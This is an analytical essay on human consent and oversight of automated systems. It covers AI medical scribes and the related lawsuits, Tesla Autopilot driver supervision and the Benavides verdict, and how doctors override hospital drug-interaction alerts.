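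Patients have good reasons to agree to AI scribes. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors around Toronto, many of whom said the scribes let them look at their patients instead of typing. One said their mental health patients felt more heard.

Doctors most often ask patients during the visit for spoken permission to document it with AI, according to *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025). This makes it awkward to refuse. As one physician told the researchers, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Asking earlier, at registration, would ease some of the pressure, but patients might then agree to a form without reading it.

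A proper explanation also takes time. One of the Toronto doctors needed two to five minutes of a ten- to fifteen-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. The same doctor did not feel confident answering patients' questions about data storage and access.

Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, describe a similar problem. El Observador's *Your Medical Provider Might Be Recording Your Mental Health Care Visits* (2026) reports that they must get consent before using Abridge, but that the consent process does not cover where the recordings go, how long they are kept or who has access to them. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker on a bargaining committee, says that managers refused to show staff the safeguards and told them only that Kaiser complies with the law. She is in a dispute with her employer, so her account may be one-sided. If it is accurate, therapists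 cannot tell patients what the safeguards are.

The missing details seem to matter to patients. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had already encountered an AI scribe. Of these, 84 agreed to its use when given a brief description, but only 57 agreed when given a longer one that covered the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. The size of the drop is uncertain because these were survey answers from a small, well-educated group and the researchers did not assign the descriptions at random. Almost all the patients said knowing who had access to the recordings was important to their decision.

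Far fewer people refuse in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report on more than 2.5 million uses at Kaiser in California, where under 0.5% of patients refused. A hospital cannot tell from a low refusal rate why this gap exists. People may object more readily in a survey than in life, they may find it hard to refuse a doctor who is waiting to start, or they may never have taken in the notice, which might have been only a sign.

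Some people refuse. One patient in the Toronto study agreed to the scribe and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another would not let his doctor record a sensitive conversation even after the doctor promised to delete it. Patients can also protect themselves by saying less, which may be worse for their care. In the New York survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was running, and 51% about illegal activity.

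### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo visited a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego in July 2025, three months after Sharp started using Abridge, an ambient AI tool. He says he learned from his medical notes that the visit had been recorded. In late November, he filed a proposed class action against Sharp in a California court, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review.

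*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes the complaint's two main allegations. The first is that Sharp recorded patients without telling them or letting them opt out, although California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. The second is that Abridge automatically added statements to medical charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened. Saucedo also says that when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

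No court has established these allegations. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation, and as of late 2026 news outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling, a dismissal or a settlement. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients and, according to ArcaMax, cites a state law allowing damages of $5,000 per violation. At one violation per patient, damages for 100,000 patients would total $500 million.

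The allegation about the charts is more troubling. The sentence might have come from a standard template, with no intent to deceive. But a hospital normally uses the chart to prove that a patient agreed, and if software adds the sentence to every note, the sentence is not evidence of consent. Hospital staff who checked the records also couldn't tell whether doctors were asking.

Other patients say they got too little information. National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* describes a suit alleging that Allegheny Health Network told patients about an AI tool but not that Abridge would receive their conversations and could keep them for commercial purposes. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* reports that a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in November 2026, alleging that the vendor used recordings of paediatric visits to improve its models.

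A vendor's own use of the recordings may matter a great deal in these cases. In August 2026, a federal court in California let recording claims proceed against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes online meetings. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* explains that the court treated Otter as an outside eavesdropper because it allegedly kept the conversations and trained its models on them. A company that only transcribed for its customer might have counted as the customer's tool. The decision came early in the case and did not involve a hospital, but patients suing over scribes could make the same argument.

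Patients who dispute a note may struggle to check it against the recording. The AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington State likened exam-room audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and held that patients have no right to it. Someone in Saucedo's position might therefore be unable to obtain the recording that would show whether anybody had asked for his consent.

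### Refusing a recording and judging a model

A patient can decide whether to have her visit recorded without understanding AI. She needs to know that the doctor would like to record it, who will receive the recording, how long they will keep it and what they may do with it. She also needs to know that the doctor will still treat her if she refuses. A doctor with the right information could explain all this in plain language, and the patient could immediately ask for the microphone to stay off.

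Refusing AI is harder when it makes the diagnosis. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays with no radiologist on site. They say patients do not learn that AI read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human check. Brown and Yamoah base this on published documents and did not interview patients. Even a patient who knew about the AI might have to choose between it and no screening.

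Telling her how accurate the software is would not help much. An early validation study in Tanzania reported an "area under the curve" of 0.84, which means that the software gives a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it 84% of the time. A patient cannot work out from this figure how likely her own result is to be wrong, because that also depends on the score at which the clinic sends people for further tests and on how common tuberculosis is among the people it screens.

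Many doctors cannot do this calculation either. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 2007 that they had asked 160 gynaecologists about a screening test for a cancer that affects 1% of women. The test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and nine of them test positive, but so do about 89 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has roughly a one in eleven chance of having cancer. Only 21% of the gynaecologists picked the right answer from four options, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. Most put the woman's chance of having cancer at 81% or 90%.

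Patients are better placed to catch mistakes about themselves. One of the Toronto doctors found that a scribe had listed heartburn as the main diagnosis of a patient who had mentioned it only in passing. Another found that a note left out a patient's metastatic cancer, because doctor and patient both knew about it and neither had said it aloud. Either patient could have spotted the error by reading the note, without knowing the software's error rate.

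## Drivers who are told to supervise the car

A driver who supervises a car's software has a few seconds to catch a mistake, perhaps after months without a serious one, whereas a patient who reads her doctor's note the next day can still ask for a correction.

In partial automation, software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, which includes cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class such systems as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the driver is still responsible for the driving.

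### How carmakers try to keep drivers watching

Drivers first get written information. In a court brief, Tesla (2025) describes an owner's manual on the touchscreen that explains what Autopilot cannot do. Before using Autosteer for the first time, the driver must switch it on in a menu while parked and accept a statement of its limits. Each later time the driver starts Autopilot, the car displays a message to keep both hands on the wheel, pay attention and be ready to take over.

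Sensors monitor the driver. One measures the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel, and some cars also have a cabin camera that tracks where the driver is looking. The steering sensor is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road closely while holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to register.

If the driver does not respond, the car shows a visual reminder, then sounds an alert, and eventually locks her out of Autopilot. Quimbee's case summary *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports expert testimony that a locked-out driver could once restart Autopilot immediately by shifting into park and back into drive.

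### What investigators found in Tesla crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

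In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. These crashes killed 14 people. In another 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had turned off Autosteer by accident. A firm enough tug on the wheel cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed while drifting out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 of these accidental overrides in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

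Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. The last column of the table converts those times into distances at 70 mph, although the cars were travelling at various speeds.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Distance covered at 70 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 63 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 63 to 156 m |
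| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 156 to 313 m |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 313 m or more |

According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of 135 Autopilot crashes. The drivers had nonetheless satisfied Autopilot's attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among carmakers because it monitored drivers weakly while letting them use the system very freely. Rival systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed, while Autosteer resisted and switched off, which can discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much.

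These figures leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. They also include no comparison with drivers of ordinary cars, who sometimes crash while looking at their phones too. But they do show that most of these hazards left enough time for a person to react.

### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas in the United States, and updated their software. The update enlarged the alerts on some models and made the attention checks stricter in some situations. Drivers would now lose Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera. The update also added a setting that made an accidental tug on the wheel cancel the cruise control along with the automatic steering, so that the car would slow noticeably.

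Four months later, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update worked. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. The new setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off even while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

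Twenty crashes are too few to show whether the update made driving safer, especially with no figure for miles driven. The camera test is more worrying because it suggests that a driver could avoid the stricter checks by covering the lens.

### How drivers adapt

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to partial automation. In the study, released in 2020, Ian Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten of them drove a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement when using the system, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but a study of only the first day would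 have missed this change.

Reminders change what drivers do, though they may not make drivers more attentive. In a study released in 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. They usually responded within seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and after the first week the reminders escalated 64% less often. David Harkey, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do just that. Reminders this frequent could also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings as they receive more of them.

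Other carmakers' systems have the same problem. In 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes are probably better than steering sensors. But Ford's BlueCruise has such a camera, and in January 2025 NHTSA expanded an investigation into crashes in which cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles.

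### Why watching is harder than driving

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small regular steps and report the occasional double step. The task was easy, but within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Steering an ordinary car usually keeps the driver's eyes on the road because it needs constant small corrections. Autosteer makes those corrections for her, and as the software improves, she has fewer reasons to look. A driver who had to intervene every ten miles would stay alert, but at one intervention every 10,000 miles, a typical American driver would go about nine months between emergencies.

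Once a driver looks up at the road, she needs time to understand what she sees. In a 2016 simulator study by Siby Samuel and colleagues, drivers taking over from an automated system needed about eight seconds before they could anticipate hazards as well as people who had been driving all along. Those drivers were given a signal to take over, but a partially automated car that fails to recognise an obstacle may not give one.

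At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres a second. Britain's Highway Code gives a stopping distance of 96 metres at that speed, 21 to react and 75 to brake. Suppose a stationary lorry becomes visible five seconds ahead, or 156 metres away. A driver who is watching can stop with 60 metres to spare. If she looks up two seconds late, she has 94 metres left and hits the lorry at about 12 mph. If she looks up three seconds late, she hits it at about 47 mph. If she needed the full eight seconds to understand the road, her car would travel 250 metres in that time.

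### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph but was pressing the accelerator and doing about 62. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, whose owners had stopped to look at the stars, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and left her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, with a brain injury and broken bones.

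McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely and would have avoided the crash if he had been paying attention. He also testified that he had "trusted the technology too much" and had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead, as Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reports.

McGee said he saw and heard no warnings before the crash, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025). Tesla says that in the 75 seconds before the crash, the car sounded one alert telling him to put his hands on the wheel and displayed four visual warnings, including one that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Both accounts could be partly true, since he may have missed messages on a screen he was not looking at, or meant that nothing warned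 him of a collision. Tesla's collision warning covered only vehicles in the car's own lane, so it did not cover the parked Tahoe.

McGee settled separately with the victims. In their case against Tesla, the victims alleged that Autopilot should not have worked on a road it was not designed for, that its driver monitoring was too weak, that the car should have warned McGee or braked, and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let these claims go to trial. She ruled that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She also thought that drivers might struggle to find the risks in the touchscreen manual.

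In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes 33% of the total, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, mainly arguing that McGee alone caused the crash. Its best argument, about the brakes, is that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented a crash at that speed, in the dark, with the driver's foot on the accelerator, and that the plaintiffs never named one that could. It also says that cars programmed to brake for objects outside their lane would sometimes brake for nothing and cause other accidents.

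The argument is weaker on driver monitoring. Tesla says McGee was in control because the car detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. But he was looking for his phone, and the sensor could not detect that. By Tesla's count, four cars at the time monitored drivers with cameras, and a Cadillac limited its hands-free system to mapped roads. Tesla replies that nobody knows whether a camera would have made McGee look up. That is fair, but if the system had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, he would have had to steer and might have kept his eyes on the road.

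Tesla also argues that McGee never read the manual, so flaws in its warnings could not have caused the crash. Florida courts have accepted this reasoning in other cases. The odd result is that a company could rely on its warnings if the driver read them and escape liability for bad ones if he did not. Since so few people read manuals, carmakers would have little reason to improve their warnings.

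In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups told the appeals court the verdict could stifle innovation, while an association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict. Tesla may pay less even if it loses on liability. It argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

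### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to a human operator absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

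McGee fits Elish's idea less well. He chose to speed and to reach for his phone, and he could have braked at any moment. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) says the verdict should put Tesla on notice that its "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. Still, the jury gave McGee most of the blame, which seems reasonable. Elish's idea is more useful as an objection to Tesla's claim that McGee deserves all of it. NHTSA described this kind of misuse as foreseeable, and a company can take steps to address it if it can foresee that drivers will stop watching.

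### Risks to people who never agreed

McGee had at least accepted a statement of Autopilot's limits, but Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to anything. "I feel like we were experimented on," Angulo told an NBC interviewer in 2023, as quoted in *Experts lay into Tesla safety in federal autopilot trial*. People can be at risk even in their own homes. In 2026 federal investigators found that a Tesla driver in Texas had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator before his car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

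Even if McGee had read and understood the whole manual, his consent would not have covered Benavides. Better disclosure might make drivers more careful, but the people they might hit would still not have consented.

Defenders of the technology can reply that pedestrians do not consent to ordinary cars either. If drivers needed permission from everyone they might injure, nobody could drive. Societies permit the risk and control it with licences, traffic laws, liability and insurance, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks each bystander must agree, but it makes the case for partial automation depend on how well those protections work.

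Regulation and the courts worked slowly in Benavides's case. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not need a regulator's approval to release Autopilot in 2015, and the recall came eight years later. In 2019, Florida did not require most drivers to carry insurance for injuries they caused to other people. The victims had to sue, and Tesla was still contesting the award more than seven years after the crash.

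In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed judging such risks by comparing how much danger each party imposes on the other. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally, and he thought neither owes the other compensation merely for creating that ordinary risk, though someone who imposes much more risk than she faces in return does. A couple standing beside a parked car endanger almost nobody, but that is true of pedestrians near any road. On Fletcher's view, the case for treating Autopilot differently from an ordinary car is therefore much stronger if it makes driving more dangerous.

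Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says the company's driver-assistance technology makes driving safer. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) quotes him telling shareholders that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year and that Tesla is doing the right thing as long as it reduces that number. A large enough reduction would be a strong reason to allow the technology, although the people it injured would still have a claim to compensation.

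### Whether supervised cars crash less

Tesla reported one crash for about every 6.4 million miles driven on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one for about every million miles in Teslas driven without it. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so a last-moment handover to the driver does not keep a crash out of the Autopilot total.

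The comparison leaves out where people drive. They use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians and fewer crashes per mile. Suppose ordinary cars crash once every million miles in town and once every four million on motorways. A system that made no difference to safety but that people used only on motorways would appear four times as safe as driving in town. Comparisons with the national average are even less reliable, because the average car is older than a Tesla and Tesla largely counts crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag, and that Tesla does not learn of every severe crash.

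In 2024, independent studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and an affiliated institute compared crash records for Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. Nissans with the system did crash less often, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers would rarely have been using it. Something else about those cars, such as better headlights, may explain the difference. These were older systems, so newer ones could do better.

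The evidence is much stronger for automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is close but otherwise leaves the driving to the driver. In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported that these systems cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by about half in recent models. Drivers can have this protection without partial automation, and software monitors the road, so the protection doesn't depend on a person staying alert.

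## Hospital drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Unlike automatic emergency braking, which acts without asking the driver, hospital prescribing software usually only warns the doctor of a possible mistake, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. Researchers have counted these dismissals since at least 2000, so drug alerts provide one of the longest records of how professionals respond to machine warnings.

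When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record, including allergies, age, kidney function and other drugs. If the order breaks a rule, the software shows an alert to the doctor, but normally not to the patient. The doctor can then change or cancel the order, or override the alert, which may take only a click. Some alerts also require a reason for the override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors most often gave the reason "will monitor" or said that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

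Most of these systems are rule-based. The software applies rules that experts wrote, such as a list of drugs that doctors should not combine, and does not learn from data. Hospitals still use such systems, including one in Brazil that Santos, Okumura and colleagues (2026) studied in *Shifting patterns in clinical pharmacy interventions*. But a doctor interrupted by an alert faces the same decision whether a fixed rule or a trained model produced it.

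### How often doctors override alerts

Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The lowest figure is doubtful because the review attributes it to a study of hospital inpatients by Karen Nanji and colleagues, but that study's own summary gives 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Nanji's group did find a lower rate in an earlier study of outpatients, where doctors overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%, according to HealthExec's *Study*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, by Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), found that the software at two Saudi hospitals produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug order and that doctors overrode 95% of the alerts.

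The override rate also depends on the kind of alert. Adrian Wong and colleagues studied six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Doctors overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function, but only 2% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. The researchers suggest that the alerts for older patients were the most specific to the patient.

### Whether the overrides were right

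To find out whether an override was a mistake, researchers have pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart and judge the override against agreed criteria. In Nanji and colleagues' inpatient study, which covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate overall, but the rate varied widely.

| What the alert was about | Overrides judged appropriate |
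| --- | --- |
| A duplicate drug | 98% |
| An allergy | 96.5% |
| A substitute from the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| A substitute because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| A substitute because of kidney function | 2.2% |

Wong and colleagues' reviewers approved a larger share of the overrides, 81.6% of the 2,448 they examined. Their examples show why a doctor might be right to dismiss an alert. Some patients' records listed an allergy to a pill that combines paracetamol with the opioid oxycodone. The software warned against paracetamol alone, although the oxycodone might have caused the reaction. When a doctor switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software warned about combining them because it still counted the old drug as active.

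In the same study, 87.5% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate, compared with 2.2% in Nanji's study. About half of these alerts concerned minerals such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital's previous software, which its own staff had spent years refining, had no such alerts. After the hospital replaced it with a commercial system in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

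Some overrides do seem to endanger patients. Among patients who then received the drug, Wong and colleagues found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. One patient with an already abnormal heart tracing had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode a warning about a sedating antidepressant, and died a few days later. The researchers thought the drug might have contributed. They were certain that a drug was the cause in only four of the 56 injuries they counted. Their rates also imply that roughly three quarters of the injuries followed overrides the reviewers had judged appropriate, because there were far more of those.

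Doctors who override alerts unusually often can have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care, after the clinics had screened out many unimportant ones. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and found that 68.2% were appropriate. By contrast, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and that only 29.4% of the 289 overrides experts reviewed were appropriate.

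### Why most alerts are false

When dangerous orders are rare, most drug alerts are false, as are most positive results from the cancer test that Gigerenzer and colleagues described to gynaecologists. Suppose one order in 100 is dangerous, and the software flags 90% of dangerous orders but also 10% of safe ones. In 1,000 orders, it raises nine true alerts and 99 false ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is only about 8%.

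A doctor who judged every alert correctly would therefore override 99 of the 108, or 92%. Halving the false alerts would spare her about 50 interruptions, but five in six of the remaining alerts would still be false.

| Safe orders that trigger an alert | False alerts per 1,000 orders | Alerts that are true | Alerts a perfect doctor would override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99 | 8% | 92% |
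| 5% | 49.5 | 15% | 85% |
| 2% | 19.8 | 31% | 69% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 48% | 52% |

Making the software more sensitive would help much less. If it caught all ten dangerous orders and still flagged 10% of safe ones, the share of alerts that were correct would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%.

These invented numbers are close to some real ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, 10.5% of orders triggered an alert, and experts considered only 7.3% of 382 reviewed alerts clinically relevant. But the researchers deliberately chose types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the software's alerts as a whole were probably relevant more often.

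The override rate is also a poor way to detect dangerous behaviour. In the example, a doctor who dismisses all the false alerts and three of the nine true ones lets through a third of the dangerous orders that the software caught, but her override rate is 94%, only slightly above the perfect doctor's 92%.

Expert review has a similar weakness. A doctor who dismissed all 108 alerts without reading them would be right 99 times, so reviewers would call 92% of her overrides appropriate. A high score can therefore result from bad alerts rather than good judgement. To tell whether doctors are using the alerts, researchers also need to know how often doctors accept the correct ones.

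### What repetition does

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but researchers mean different things by it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two mechanisms. In cognitive overload, a clinician receives too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. In desensitization, she gradually stops responding to an alert because she has seen it repeatedly. Hospitals would treat overload by removing useless alerts, and desensitization perhaps by changing how an alert looks.

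Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 clinical reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccination. Between a quarter and a third of each kind repeated something the clinician had already seen about the same patient that year.

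Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. An acceptance rate of 20%, for instance, would fall to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

These results support the overload explanation but do not establish the cause. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had sicker patients and more urgent things to do. Ignoring a repeated reminder can be reasonable if the clinician has already dealt with it. The study found no sign of desensitization, since responses to six new reminders did not fade over time. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

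The findings are less informative about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the alerts, so the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted them about four times as often as physicians did, but the rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%. With so few accepted, the alerts probably didn't prevent many bad prescriptions.

### Alerts that are harder to dismiss

One remedy is to make serious warnings look different from trivial ones. In a tiered system, the software might block the most dangerous orders, ask for a reason before accepting moderately risky ones, and show only a note for the rest. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) found that hospital doctors complied with interaction alerts more often when the software ranked them by severity. The study used past records and did not assign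 the designs at random, so other differences may have contributed. Labelling an alert as severe may not be enough. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study outside hospitals in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than others.

Blocking the order has a much larger effect, as Brian Strom and colleagues showed in a randomised trial published in 2010. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either usual practice or a "nearly hard stop" alert, which blocked the order unless the doctor took extra steps. The alert was meant to stop doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect.

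Doctors dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 hard-stop alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the comparison group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with warfarin and two with the antibiotic.

Accounts differ on how serious the delays were. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said that none of the four patients was harmed. Strom, however, said that the alert "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*

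It is also unclear whether the alert did more good than harm. At the comparison group's rate, doctors would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders anyway, so the hard stop led them to give up roughly 85 more. The alert also delayed four treatments. If one in 20 of those 85 orders would have caused a serious bleed, the alert prevented about four bleeds, but if only one in 100 would have, it probably prevented one or none. The trial cannot settle this because its main measure was what doctors prescribed.

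A hard stop is easier to justify for an order that is almost always a mistake. If all 108 alerts in the earlier example were hard stops, the software would block 99 safe orders to prevent nine dangerous ones. An alert that doctors can dismiss avoids most of those delays, but it protects patients only if doctors still read it.

### Using algorithms to choose the alerts

Machine learning could reduce the number of false alerts by using more of the patient's record than a fixed rule does. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a system called MedGuard on 438,596 prescriptions in Taiwan. The system raised alerts on 2.28% of the prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. This acceptance rate is far above the usual rate for drug alerts, but some doctors accepted an alert by adding a missing diagnosis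 to the record, which does not necessarily change the treatment. The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for the company behind the system.

Another system, MedAware, flags prescriptions that are unusual for similar patients. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based software. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

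The last two figures are almost certainly rates per alert. If doctors had made eight times as many changes in total, they would have had to accept the new alerts about 800 times as often as the old ones. If the figures are rates per alert, MedAware produced only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts in total and led to about a twelfth as many prescribing changes. Doctors were interrupted far less, but they may also have lost some useful warnings. MedAware can also add warnings. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. This makes MedAware more promising as a supplement to good rules than as a replacement for them.

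A filter that learns from doctors' past overrides may also perpetuate their poor decisions, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out. In Nanji and colleagues' hospital, doctors were nearly always wrong to override suggestions based on kidney function, so a filter trained on their overrides could learn to hide those alerts. To avoid this, the filter would need training on expert judgements or patient outcomes, which take longer to collect.

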